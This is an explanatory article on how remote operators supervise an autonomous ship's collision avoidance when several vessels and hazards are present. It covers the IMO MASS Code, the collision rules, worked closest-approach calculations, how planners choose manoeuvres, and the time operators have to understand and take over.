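# Human supervision of an autonomous ship's collision avoidance among many obstacles: workload and decision quality

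## What the operator does when a ship avoids collisions by itself

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can run some or all of its functions without human action. It may carry a crew who share the work with software, or it may sail with nobody on board. Its software can include a collision avoidance system, which detects other vessels and fixed hazards, predicts where the moving ones will be, and plans or carries out a change of course or speed to keep the ship clear of them.

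A person still supervises a ship that avoids collisions by itself. This is often a remote operator, who works in a remote operations centre (ROC), usually on shore, where staff monitor one or more ships and control them when needed. Older papers use the term "shore control centre". The remote operator seldom steers, and mostly judges manoeuvres that software has already worked out and steps in when one is wrong. Researchers have used mainly small simulator experiments to study how well people do this when several vessels, boats and shoals hem the ship in at once.

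In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, the first global code for autonomous ships. The code is voluntary for now, but its definitions give the field a common vocabulary.

### From the ship's sensors to the operator's screen

Under the MASS Code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), a control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision, or carrying the decision out. On a ship that avoids collisions by itself, software does all four, and a remote operator sees the results over a radio link.

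Acquisition starts with the sensors. Radar gives the distance and bearing of whatever reflects its pulses. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity, position, course and speed. Larger ships must carry one, but many small craft have none and show up only on radar or camera. Satellite positioning gives the position of the ship itself, called the own ship, and an electronic chart shows the shoals and the coastline. The software then merges the detections into tracks, ideally one for each real object.

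For every target ship, meaning any other vessel that the own ship may have to avoid, the software calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), where the two will be nearest if neither changes course or speed. Let r be the target's position relative to the own ship and v its relative velocity. The time until the CPA is TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|², and the distance between the ships at that time is DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|. A small DCPA with a short TCPA means danger. Both figures no longer hold if either ship turns, as ships in traffic do.

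The system plans a path from the tracks and follows it by sending orders to the rudder and engine. A satellite, mobile or radio link carries some of this data to the ROC, where the operator typically sees a chart with the tracks and the planned path, some camera images and a list of alerts. IMO asks designers to allow for the link's limited bandwidth and delay, and to rank the data in advance so that the important data get through when capacity drops.

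The operator's view of the situation therefore depends largely on the same processing as the ship's plan. If the software fails to track a rowing boat, the plan doesn't account for the boat and the chart display doesn't show it. The operator can then notice the boat only through the camera picture or another source that bypasses the tracking.

### The rules that a manoeuvre has to follow

A MASS should comply with the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs), as any other ship must. An operator who judges a manoeuvre needs to know a few of these rules.

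Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and all other available means. The drafters had people on a bridge in mind. National Law Review reports that the US Coast Guard, in guidance of 1 June 2026, tells owners of uncrewed vessels to have a statement ready on how the vessel and its operator will comply with the COLREGs, especially on lookout.

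Under Rule 8, a vessel must act early and substantially to avoid a collision. A change of course should be large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice readily, by eye or on radar. A series of small changes is bad practice because the other crew cannot tell what the vessel is doing. The vessel must then check that the action is working until the other vessel is finally past and clear.

Three encounters between power-driven vessels in sight of one another matter most:

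- Overtaking (Rule 13): a vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam must keep clear, and remains the overtaking vessel until it is past and clear.
- Head-on (Rule 14): two vessels meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side.
- Crossing (Rule 15): the vessel that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead.

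In an overtaking or crossing encounter, the give-way vessel must keep clear, and the stand-on vessel must at first hold its course and speed (Rule 17) so that the give-way vessel can plan around it. The stand-on vessel may act once it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rule gives no distance or time for either threshold. When a system holds course as the stand-on vessel, the operator therefore has to judge whether it is acting correctly or waiting too long.

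### One manoeuvre from alert to return

Suppose the own ship is heading north at 12 knots. A tanker is three nautical miles ahead and three to starboard, heading west at the same speed. The formulas give a TCPA of 15 minutes and a DCPA of zero, so the ships will collide unless one changes course or speed. The tanker is to starboard, so the own ship must give way.

The cycle begins with an alert. The IMO asks for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. Alarms about a dangerous target should appear at the control station that handles collision avoidance, and the operator should have to acknowledge them there.

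The proposed manoeuvre comes next. For example, the system might plan a 40-degree turn to starboard. Ignoring the time the turn takes, the own ship would then pass behind the tanker, coming no closer than about 1.45 nautical miles.

The operator now assesses the plan. They check that the system has detected everything around the ship and classified the encounter correctly, and that the turn is big enough for the tanker's officer to see. They also check that the new course has deep water and no other vessel on it. This last check corresponds to a provision in the Code that avoiding action should not create another situation with intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the environment. With one tanker in open sea, all these checks may take seconds.

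The operator then decides whether to let the manoeuvre run or intervene. An intervention is any operator action that overrides or replaces what the system is doing, such as ordering a different course, slowing the ship or steering it by remote control.

The operator also needs to watch the return to the route, which is the last step in the cycle. If the own ship in the example turned back north after only five minutes, the tanker would pass about 0.6 nautical miles away instead of 1.45.

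Some systems wait for the operator to approve a plan before turning. Others announce the plan and carry it out unless the operator vetoes it. The difference matters when the operator is slow, busy or absent. If the system needs approval, a delay reduces the passing distance. Starting the same 40-degree turn five minutes later leaves just under one nautical mile, and if the operator never answers, the ship holds its course towards the tanker. If the system needs only the absence of a veto, it carries out the plan on time without the operator's help, whether the plan is good or bad.

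The Code appears to allow both. Operators should be able to verify, "as appropriate", decisions that the system initiates, and the navigation system should alert the master when circumstances call for a departure from the voyage plan. Only the voyage plan and any modifications to it expressly need the master's approval before the system uses them. The designers and the flag state, the country in which the ship is registered, will have to decide for each ship whether a short avoiding turn counts as a modification.

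Control can also pass to the operator in two ways, which researchers call handover and takeover. In a handover, the system detects a problem, such as fog blinding its cameras, warns the operator and passes control to them. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control. The operator may get no warning before a takeover, because the system may be steering on false information without detecting the error. The Code calls the result of either an override, which it defines as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation.

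### Situation awareness and mental workload

Whether the operator makes the right decision depends in part on what psychologists call situation awareness. It has three levels, and IMO's definition in the Code follows the same division. The first is perception, such as seeing that a tanker is on the starboard bow and its bearing is not changing. The second is comprehension, which here means understanding that the ships are on a collision course and the own ship must give way. The third is projection, which is anticipating what will happen next. After the turn, the own ship will pass behind the tanker, but ten minutes later it will be close to a fishing boat that does not matter yet.

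An operator can fail at any level despite succeeding at those below it. For example, they may notice both vessels but not realize that avoiding the tanker takes the ship towards the fishing boat.

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Following one tanker on a quiet evening uses little. The same crossing may use nearly all of the operator's capacity if the tanker's officer calls on the radio while a second alarm sounds and the operator is trying to tell whether a faint radar echo is a boat or a wave. Workload and situation awareness are distinct but affect each other. An overloaded operator may stop looking at part of the screen. An operator with almost nothing to do may also stop looking, and so lose track of the traffic despite having capacity to spare.

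Under the Code's approval process, whoever seeks approval for a ship submits a summary of how tasks are divided between people and machines. The summary should allow the authorities to evaluate the operators' expected workload and cognitive support. How to measure workload and what level is too high remain open questions.

### What the MASS Code asks for

IMO (2026) announced the adoption of the Code on 21 May 2026, during the 111th session of its Maritime Safety Committee. Since 1 July 2026 the Code has applied, as a voluntary instrument, to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) where the flag state finds compliance with the existing instruments impracticable or insufficient. Its provisions use "should" throughout. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) calls the master's ability to intervene a hard condition, which is the intention but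 not yet the law. The article also describes the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, a scheme from IMO's earlier work. The definitions in the adopted text use modes of operation instead. Each function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode can change during a voyage.

Under the text, every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) should have a human master, whatever the mode of operation, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may be at a remote operations centre (ROC), but should be on board if there are people on board. Several masters may succeed one another during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment, and a new master should have enough time to establish situation awareness before taking command.

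The provisions on human oversight extend beyond the master. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operation should be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system, and intervene or override it if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and assume control, and should always be able and prepared to take over from the autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. The override for the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system, and take effect immediately. Building such an override is easier than showing that the operator will be ready to use it. The Code does not define "ample time" in minutes, and any such figure would have to depend on the traffic.

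When a ship cannot stay within its operational envelope, the documented limits within which it can operate safely, it should enter a fallback state and alert its operators. A fallback state is a predefined safe mode that should not create an intolerable risk, and a ship may have several for different failures. Traffic can itself be a limit. The Code's model for describing a ship's operations includes, as an example, a cap of "X" ships within six nautical miles, where the applicant fills in the number. A ship built to such a limit could reach its fallback state just as the water becomes crowded, when stopping might put it in the way of other ships. Liam Talbot, an engineer writing in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* in October 2026, considers fallback possibly the most complex part of the Code. He asks how a vessel can detect that it is nearing its limits and what evidence would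 prove the fallback behaviour safe. He thinks both questions are considerably harder for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey vessel.

Remote operators should have at least the qualifications required by the STCW Convention, the international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, and further training in remote operation and in the particular ship and centre. Detailed standards do not exist yet, but IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) sets out a plan to write guidance during the trial phase and mandatory standards later. One delegation objected that there was too little experience with remote operations centres to decide whether one could count as an extension of the ship's bridge.

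A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each autonomous ship it operates. It should never be possible to control a ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which one has control. If the link between them fails or degrades, the response should include a fallback state when necessary. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

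IMO plans to replace the voluntary code with a mandatory one. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable: work on the binding text in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036, and the working group that drafted the timetable admitted it was ambitious. Between the two codes, IMO plans a trial period, which it calls the experience-building phase, to gather evidence from ships in service. The committee ran out of time at its May session to discuss how this phase should work, and left the framework, reporting template and data repository to its next session, in December 2026. So as of early October 2026, IMO has yet to decide what operators and flag states will have to record about human supervision.

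## Why an encounter with many obstacles is hard to judge

The tanker in the earlier example was an easy case because nothing else was nearby and one turn removed the danger. When there is also a second ship or a shoal, a turn that solves one problem can create another, so the operator has to judge the turn against all the hazards together.

### Two crossing ships at once

Suppose the own ship again heads north at 12 knots. Target A is 4 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045 degrees (north-east) and heads west at 12 knots. Target B is 5 miles away on a bearing of 315 degrees (north-west) and heads east, also at 12 knots.

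The CPA formulas apply to each target separately. With the east component first and the north component second, A's relative position r is (2.83, 2.83) miles and its relative velocity v is (−12, −12) knots. TCPA is −(r · v) / |v|², which for A is 67.9 / 288 = 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes. For B, r is (−3.54, 3.54) and v is (12, −12), which gives about 18 minutes. DCPA is zero for both targets, so the own ship is on a collision course with each. The own ship must give way to A because A is to starboard. B is to port, so B must give way and the own ship should hold its course and speed.

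An immediate 40-degree turn to starboard increases the passing distances to about 1.4 miles from A and 1.7 miles from B, with the own ship passing behind A and well ahead of B. When two ships on a collision course have the same speed, a turn by one of them changes the direction of their relative motion by half the angle of the turn. The change here is 20 degrees, so the distances are 4 × sin 20° and 5 × sin 20°.

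If there are also fishing boats 3 miles away on a bearing of 040 degrees, lying almost still with their nets out, the same turn points the own ship straight at them, and it reaches them in 15 minutes. The table gives the closest distances in nautical miles for this turn and the alternatives, assuming for simplicity that ships turn and slow down instantly. The last column shows the result if B gives way at the same moment by turning 40 degrees to starboard.

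| Own ship's action | Distance to A | Distance to B if B holds on | Distance to B if B turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 40° to starboard, held (runs into the boats) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 40° to starboard for 10 minutes, then north | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 15° to starboard | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 40° to port | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Every option that avoids the boats has a drawback. Turning back north after ten minutes clears them by about 0.6 miles but takes the own ship across B's bow at a similar distance. A 15-degree turn leaves only half a mile to A, and A's officer may not notice such a small change. The turn to port gives the same distances as the turn to starboard, but it takes the own ship ahead of A, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid if possible. If B also turns, as the rules require, the two turns cancel out and the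 ships are on a collision course again.

A heavy ship may need several minutes to lose half its speed, and other crews notice a change of speed less readily than a change of course, so slowing down may not be the best option even if it looks best in theory. If the own ship slows and B turns to pass behind it as usual, B will come closer than if it had kept its course and speed. The operator therefore can't rate the plan "slow to 6 knots" without some idea of what B's officer will do next.

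### What grows with the number of ships

With n targets, the own ship has n relationships to check, each with its own closest point of approach (CPA) and its own duty under the rules. The targets also have n(n − 1)/2 relationships among themselves, which is 10 for five targets and 45 for ten. Most of these don't matter at any given moment, and an experienced navigator probably dismisses many of them at a glance. But a target that manoeuvres to avoid another can still disrupt the own ship's plan.

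In the example, A and B will pass 0.7 miles apart in about 16 minutes if both keep their course and speed. A's officer might find that too close and turn 20 degrees to port to make room. This would be understandable, but it would break the rules because A should hold its course for the own ship. The own ship's 40-degree starboard turn would then leave it 0.7 miles from A instead of 1.4. An operator considering only the own ship and A would have no reason to expect A's turn.

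The own ship's encounters with different ships can also be at different stages. In *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea*, Burmeister and Constapel (2021) divide an encounter into four stages. The first is before there is a risk of collision. The other three follow Rule 17, under which the stand-on ship must first keep its course and speed, then may act, and finally must act. The own ship could be required to give way to ship A while already being allowed to act to avoid ship B, which has failed to give way. Most of the avoidance algorithms in their survey covered only the first two stages.

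Software can simplify the problem by ignoring most targets when it chooses a manoeuvre. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a deliberately simple system that calculates the CPA for every target, ranks the targets by risk and responds to only one of them in each decision interval. It always responds with half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. In the example, it would probably pick A, the nearer ship, and might then turn towards the fishing boats. An operator can easily predict what such a system will do, but has to assess the other vessels without its help.

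### Rules for pairs of ships

The own ship in the example should turn or slow down early for A and hold its course and speed for B, but it cannot do both. The COLREGs don't say how to combine these duties. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) notes that the rules cover pairs of vessels and do not explicitly address encounters of more than two. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *FURIOUS* that the drafters based the rules on one-on-one encounters.

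Human navigators use judgement where the rules fall short. Rule 2(b) lets them depart from the other rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. Newman and co-authors, writing about unmanned vessels in 2006, observed that the rules depend heavily on human common sense, especially when several apply at once. A programmer has to replace this common sense with explicit rules. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning* proposes what it describes as the first systematic way to extend the pairwise rules to any number of vessels.

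The conflict is mild in the open-sea version of the example, because a starboard turn takes the own ship clear of both targets. It gets worse when a faster ship is overtaking on the starboard side while another crosses from starboard. The own ship must give way to the crossing ship, usually by turning to starboard, but that turn takes it across the path of the overtaking ship, whose crew expects it to keep its course and speed.

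Even when the own ship finds a good compromise, the other crews may misread it. B's officer expects the own ship to hold its course but sees it turn. The officer may not realise that the own ship is turning to avoid A, and may conclude that it has taken over the job of keeping clear of B.

Some of the conflict comes from vague wording. Terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, as *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes, so each developer must choose one. The COLREGs also give no exact angle at which a head-on encounter becomes a crossing. *Staying on Spec* (2026), on compliance-monitoring software, counts an approach within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) uses 5 degrees and mentions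 earlier studies that used 15. If a ship approaches from 8 degrees on the port bow, both ships should turn to starboard under the 10-degree limit, but under the 5-degree limit the own ship may have to keep its course and speed. The operator needs to know which limit the software uses and to remember that the other ship's officer doesn't follow either one.

### Intentions, small craft and the meaning of things

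Planners often assume, as the CPA formulas do, that no vessel turns, because they have no better prediction. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (2016), extend each target's track in a straight line and warn that this assumption can be poor and potentially dangerous in some situations. They also point out that a target that obeys the rules can create more danger than one that keeps going straight. In the example, B's turn creates more danger when the own ship has turned to port.

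Some newer planners predict the other vessel's response. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), each of two vessels plans its own path and forecasts the other's. The vessels completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without colliding or breaking the rules. In one crossing, the stand-on vessel had not yet started to move, so the give-way vessel planned to go straight ahead, then changed its plan two seconds later, once the other had picked up speed. Such a correction is easy for a supervisor to follow when the only other vessel runs similar software, but it would be harder to follow among several crews with different habits.

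Measurement errors add to the uncertainty. Johansen and colleagues test a plan's robustness by changing each target's speed by 1 metre per second and its bearing by 3 degrees. In the worked example, an error of 1 metre per second in B's speed shifts the DCPA by about 0.4 miles. That shift hardly matters if the planned distance is 1.7 miles, but it is serious if the fishing boats have already reduced the distance to 0.6 miles.

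Small craft without an AIS transponder are a bigger problem. The system has to estimate their course and speed from radar or camera detections, and a small boat can change both within seconds. Burmeister and Constapel found that most of the published algorithms that named their sensors relied on AIS and standard radar. Only two of the publications mentioned cameras, and most assumed perfect information.

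Other hazards are visible, but judging the danger requires knowing what they mean. A blue-and-white flag on a buoy can signal divers below, and a burning boat calls for more room than its position and speed suggest. A planner that uses only positions and speeds cannot recognise these meanings. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, AI models that answer questions about images in words, could help. They used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person overboard, a fire or a sign. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether the model recognised the hazard, explained why it mattered and suggested a sensible response.

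The best models had average scores of about 0.87, and some that answered in under ten seconds reached about 0.83. But 64% of the answers about diver's flags were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for a person overboard and 1% for fire. Some weak answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard. An operator could easily conclude from such advice that the system had interpreted the scene correctly.

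Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated the possible paths in each scene. In 68% of scenes, the best model chose a path that at least 60% of the raters accepted. Staying put would have satisfied the raters in 45%. The models were from 2025, and another AI model scored their descriptions. Every scene contained a hazard, so the scores don't measure how often the models would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

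### How a common planner chooses a manoeuvre

The planner that Johansen and colleagues described is a form of model predictive control, a method in which software simulates the results of possible actions, carries out the best one for a short time, and then starts again with new data. Their version, simulation-based model predictive control, works in five steps:

1. The planner lists the candidates. It combines 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, with four engine commands: keep speed, slow forward, stop and full reverse. This makes 52 candidates.
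2. It simulates the own ship's path for each candidate, including the effects of wind and current, and predicts the targets' tracks.
3. For each target i and each future moment t, it calculates a collision cost C × R. The factor C = K × |v₀ − vᵢ|² grows with the square of the relative speed, where K is a weight for that target. The factor R = (d_safe / d)^q / (t − t₀)^p grows as the predicted distance d shrinks and as the danger gets closer in time. R is zero if d is greater than the safety distance d_safe. The planner adds a penalty κ if the candidate would break Rule 14 or 15 towards that target.
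4. It takes the highest of these values over all targets and moments, and adds two further costs. The cost f covers departures from the planned course and speed and changes to the previous command, and is higher for turns to port. The cost g covers the risk of grounding. The total is H = max(C × R + κ × μ) + f + g, where μ is 1 if the candidate breaks a rule and 0 if not.
5. It sends the candidate with the lowest H to the autopilot, and repeats the process about every five seconds.

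When there is only one other ship in open water, an operator can usually tell from the traffic display why the autonomous ship chose its maneuver, without knowing any of the weights its collision-avoidance system uses. The autonomous ship turns to starboard because the other ship is ahead or to starboard, and its path passes behind the other ship or leaves it to port.

The two-ship example is already more difficult. Without the fishing boats, a 45-degree turn to port or starboard passes A at 1.5 miles and B at 1.9. Yet with Johansen and colleagues' typical values of q = 4 and p = 1, a safety distance of 2 miles and the same K for both ships, the collision cost of the starboard turn is about three times that of the port turn and about twice that of slowing to 6 knots. After the starboard turn, the own ship and A approach each other at 22 knots and are closest in ten minutes. After the port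 turn, they approach at only 9 knots and are closest in 24 minutes. Most navigators would expect the starboard turn, but the system will choose it only if the developer weighted the penalties for breaking rules, turning to port and slowing down heavily enough.

The formula also takes the highest collision cost among the targets rather than adding them up. In this example, the starboard turn's collision cost comes entirely from A, and the port turn's comes from B. An operator who asks why the planner preferred one turn to the other is therefore comparing dangers from two ships, although the chart shows only one path.

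Small differences in traffic can reverse the decision. In one of Johansen and colleagues' simulations, several ships cross from starboard and the own ship turns to starboard until all of them have passed on its port side. In a similar simulation with six ships, the own ship turns to port, passes ahead of five and goes behind the sixth, because the ships stay just far enough away that the planner does not apply the crossing rule. That distance is a software setting that an operator cannot infer from the traffic alone.

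The assumptions about other ships matter as much. In one difficult crossing from port, the planner first found a path between the other ships that was safe but not very robust. When the researchers added errors in those ships' speed and bearing, the autonomous ship stopped and waited for them to pass. In another simulation, one ship overtook the autonomous ship while another crossed from starboard. The basic planner would have made a string of course changes, which the researchers called very unpredictable. When the planner also considered that the other ships might follow the rules, its ship slowed briefly and then made a single turn.

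Because the planner penalizes changes to its previous command, its choice also depends on what it was doing a few seconds earlier, so two identical traffic pictures can produce different plans. The penalty is meant to make the ship more predictable to others, and it probably does, but it is one more thing the operator can't see. Johansen and colleagues say that choosing the weights is critically important, has ethical and legal as well as technical aspects, and takes a long time because the weights interact.

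Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, asked four experienced deck officers to judge a version of this type of planner whose total cost is the sum of seven terms. The officers watched four recorded encounters, which they could pause and rewind, on a display that also compared the plan with alternatives. All four accepted the plan in both encounters with a single ship. One reported paying little attention to the explanations in the first, because the path was enough to understand it. Three officers rejected the plan when two ships approached head-on. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a rule. One officer rejected the plan when the own ship had to give way to one crossing ship and stand on for another, as in the worked example.

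The study was very small, with no time pressure, no shoals and perfect knowledge of where the targets were. It cannot show how often officers misjudge a plan, or whether those who rejected one were right. But it suggests that experienced officers disagree more when there are several ships, even if they can pause the recording.

### What researchers count as a complex encounter

Planners may face fewer obstacles in tests than at sea. Burmeister and Constapel reviewed 48 publications from 2015 to 2020 and found only two that tested a planner with more than ten vessels. Another 14 tested only single encounters, and about half did not state the number of targets. Most tests ran in the developers' own simulators. Only one publication specifically covered traffic separation schemes, the shipping lanes used in many busy coastal waters.

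The survey is five years old, and larger tests may have appeared since, but the recent ones described here are still small. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention* reports two simulations near shallow water, one with a head-on ship and the other with a head-on ship and a ship crossing from starboard. The closest distances were about 552 and 597 metres, or roughly 0.3 nautical miles. The two-vessel trials on urban waterways are even smaller.

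The number of ships is a poor measure of an encounter's difficulty. When all the obstacles are on one side, a single large turn can avoid them all, while two ships and a few fishing boats can leave less choice. Difficulty also depends on how the obstacles behave, including whether they react. Johansen and colleagues ran simulations with up to eight obstacles, some of which changed course and speed at random. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (2019) used only three scenarios, but they included several rules in force at once and obstacles that ignored the rules. The planner avoided a collision in all three.

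Researchers who study the human supervisor have tried to define complexity more carefully. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues call a situation highly complex if something such as a buoy or another ship limits the own ship's avoiding manoeuvre. They created 70 situations, varying complexity separately from the type of encounter, the own ship's duty, the density of traffic, the presence of land, and whether the target was restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. To check the situations, two independent navigators in a workshop identified the type of encounter and the action required in each, and rated its realism, complexity and likelihood.

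To keep the set manageable, the researchers allowed only one ship at a time to be on a collision course with the own ship, and never required the own ship to give way and stand on at the same time. They also left out grounding, bad weather and technical failures. These limits are reasonable for an experiment, since each additional conflict makes it harder to tell what caused an operator's mistake. But they exclude the encounter with A and B. If operators do well in the set's "high complexity" situations, that shows they can judge a manoeuvre with little room, but not that they can resolve conflicting duties towards two ships.

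## How much time the operator has to understand and take over

The deck officers who judged Jose and colleagues' recorded encounters could pause and rewind them. An operator supervising a real ship cannot, and their time budget runs from the alert to the last moment when an avoiding manoeuvre still works.

Whether a manoeuvre works depends on the passing distance the operator wants and which turns are available. Suppose the alert comes when the tanker from the first example is on a collision course with 15 minutes to go. The ships have the same speed, so a turn of δ degrees at range R gives a passing distance of R × sin(δ/2). R shrinks by about 0.28 nautical miles a minute. The table shows how long the own ship has after the alert to get onto its new course.

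| Turn to starboard | To pass at 1 mile | To pass at half a mile |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 4.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 60° | 7.9 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 90° | 10.0 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

An operator who is running late can order a bigger turn if nothing else is around, but other obstacles may rule that out. If shoals to the east prevent any turn beyond 40 degrees, the time the operator has to take over and still pass at a mile falls from ten minutes to less than five. Operators therefore often have less time in a crowded encounter, even though they have more to work out.

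The table treats turns as instant, but a real ship takes time to respond to its rudder, which leaves the operator less time to understand and take over. In research on automated cars, an earlier approach counted only the time a driver needs to perceive and react. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* makes a similar correction by adding the time needed for braking.

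If the system turns without waiting for approval, the operator usually has less time to stop a bad plan, because they have to find the fault before the turn begins. They can still override the system after that, but doing so reverses a turn that other crews have already seen and may be responding to.

### The steps between the alert and the manoeuvre

In *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019), Marilia Ramos, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh use hierarchical task analysis to break down what an operator on shore must do when a ship has to avoid a collision into smaller and smaller tasks. They sort the tasks with a model of how people think, then identify how each could fail. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues count 22 possible errors in that analysis. Some concern information,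 such as failing to identify what set off the alert, failing to recognise an object or misreading a display. Others concern commands: giving none, giving one too late, giving a wrong one, or giving the right one to the wrong ship, which can happen only when the operator supervises several ships.

A list of the operator's tasks leaves out what the ship's software is doing at the same time. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) presents a method that covers both. The analyst first lays out the whole encounter in a flowchart called an event sequence diagram, then breaks down the tasks of the operator and the autonomous system side by side, marking where one depends on the other to show how a failure spreads between them. The Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* describes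 two relevant types of task. A parallel task, such as keeping watch on the traffic, must continue throughout to support the others. A trigger task's outcome determines whether another task starts.

In a handover, an alert prompts the operator to start work and marks the start of their time budget. In a takeover, as when the software has missed a rowing boat, the operator can find the problem only by watching continuously. The time budget then starts when the danger first becomes visible to them, and most of it may pass before they notice anything.

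### A budget for one target and for six

Task analysis gives the order of the steps, but their durations have to be measured, and hardly any measurements exist for encounters with many obstacles. The times below are illustrative assumptions. They apply to an operator already sitting at the right workstation, and allow ten seconds to find each target on the display and twenty to check the plan against it.

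| Step | One target | Six targets |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 s | 5 s |
| Reach the controls and select the ship | 10 s | 10 s |
| Find the relevant targets | 10 s | 60 s |
| Judge the plan against them | 20 s | 120 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 30 s |
| Give the order | 10 s | 10 s |
| Wait for the ship to respond | 60 s | 60 s |
| **Total** | **2 min 5 s** | **4 min 55 s** |

The operator has about 4 minutes 40 seconds to understand the situation and take over if a 40-degree turn is to pass the tanker at a mile. With one target, they have more than two and a half minutes to spare, but with six they are 15 seconds late, even though the tanker is no closer.

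Some methods for estimating human error rely heavily on comparing the time an action requires with the time available. *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) mentions one, HCR, which estimates the probability of an error from the required time divided by the available time. The ratio here is 0.45 for one target and 1.05 for six. Most other methods add factors such as training, stress and the quality of the display.

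The result for six targets is sensitive to the assumptions. An experienced navigator who finds all six and then dismisses three saves a minute of judging and finishes with 45 seconds to spare. But the table also leaves out the relationships between the 15 pairs of targets. If a third of these needed ten seconds' thought each, the same navigator would finish about five seconds late.

The plan may change while the operator is studying it. Finding, judging and deciding take three and a half minutes in the six-target column. A planner like the one Johansen and colleagues describe, which recalculates about every five seconds, would run about 42 times in that period. The path will usually stay much the same, partly because the planner penalises changes. If the path does change, the operator may approve a manoeuvre that the planner has already replaced.

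### When to raise the alert

Alerting the operator 30 minutes before the collision instead of 15 would give them almost 20 minutes for the same 40-degree turn, but the prediction is less accurate that early.

Suppose the system misestimates the tanker's speed by one metre per second, the error that Johansen and colleagues used in their robustness tests. This shifts the predicted passing distance by about 0.1 miles when predicting five minutes ahead, 0.3 miles at 15 minutes and 0.7 miles at 30 minutes. If the system alerts the operator whenever it predicts a distance below half a mile, then at 30 minutes it could raise an alarm about a ship that will pass safely at a mile, or fail to warn of one on a collision course.

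Better sensors would reduce this error but not the uncertainty about what people will do. Half an hour ahead, many encounters look dangerous because the give-way vessel hasn't yet had reason to turn, and they will resolve themselves. An alert about each of them would describe the geometry correctly but wouldn't help the operator. On the assumptions above, getting from the alert to a decision takes 55 seconds with one target, so ten unnecessary alerts an hour would divert the operator's attention for about nine minutes. Ramos and colleagues cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the number of alarms within a few minutes overwhelmed the operators.

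A late alert has the opposite fault, in that the operator has time to obey it but not to assess it. Five minutes before the collision, the prediction is good and the alarm is nearly always justified, but only an immediate 90-degree turn will still give a mile of clearance.

One compromise is to warn in stages, as *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) proposes for river traffic. An early stage could mark a target as worth watching without requiring a response, so that the operator does some of the work of finding and understanding targets before the alert that starts the time budget. This helps most when the operator has attention to spare beforehand, which is less likely when several encounters develop together.

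### What researchers have measured

Shyshova and colleagues ran some of the first takeover experiments for highly automated inland vessels, presented in 2024. According to Christensen and colleagues, the results suggest that takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, so that figure is best read as a lower bound for an easy case. In the illustrative budget, an operator with one target needs 65 seconds before the ship begins to respond, and most of the difference comes from how much checking is assumed. Christensen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which having 20 seconds rather than 60 materially affected takeover.

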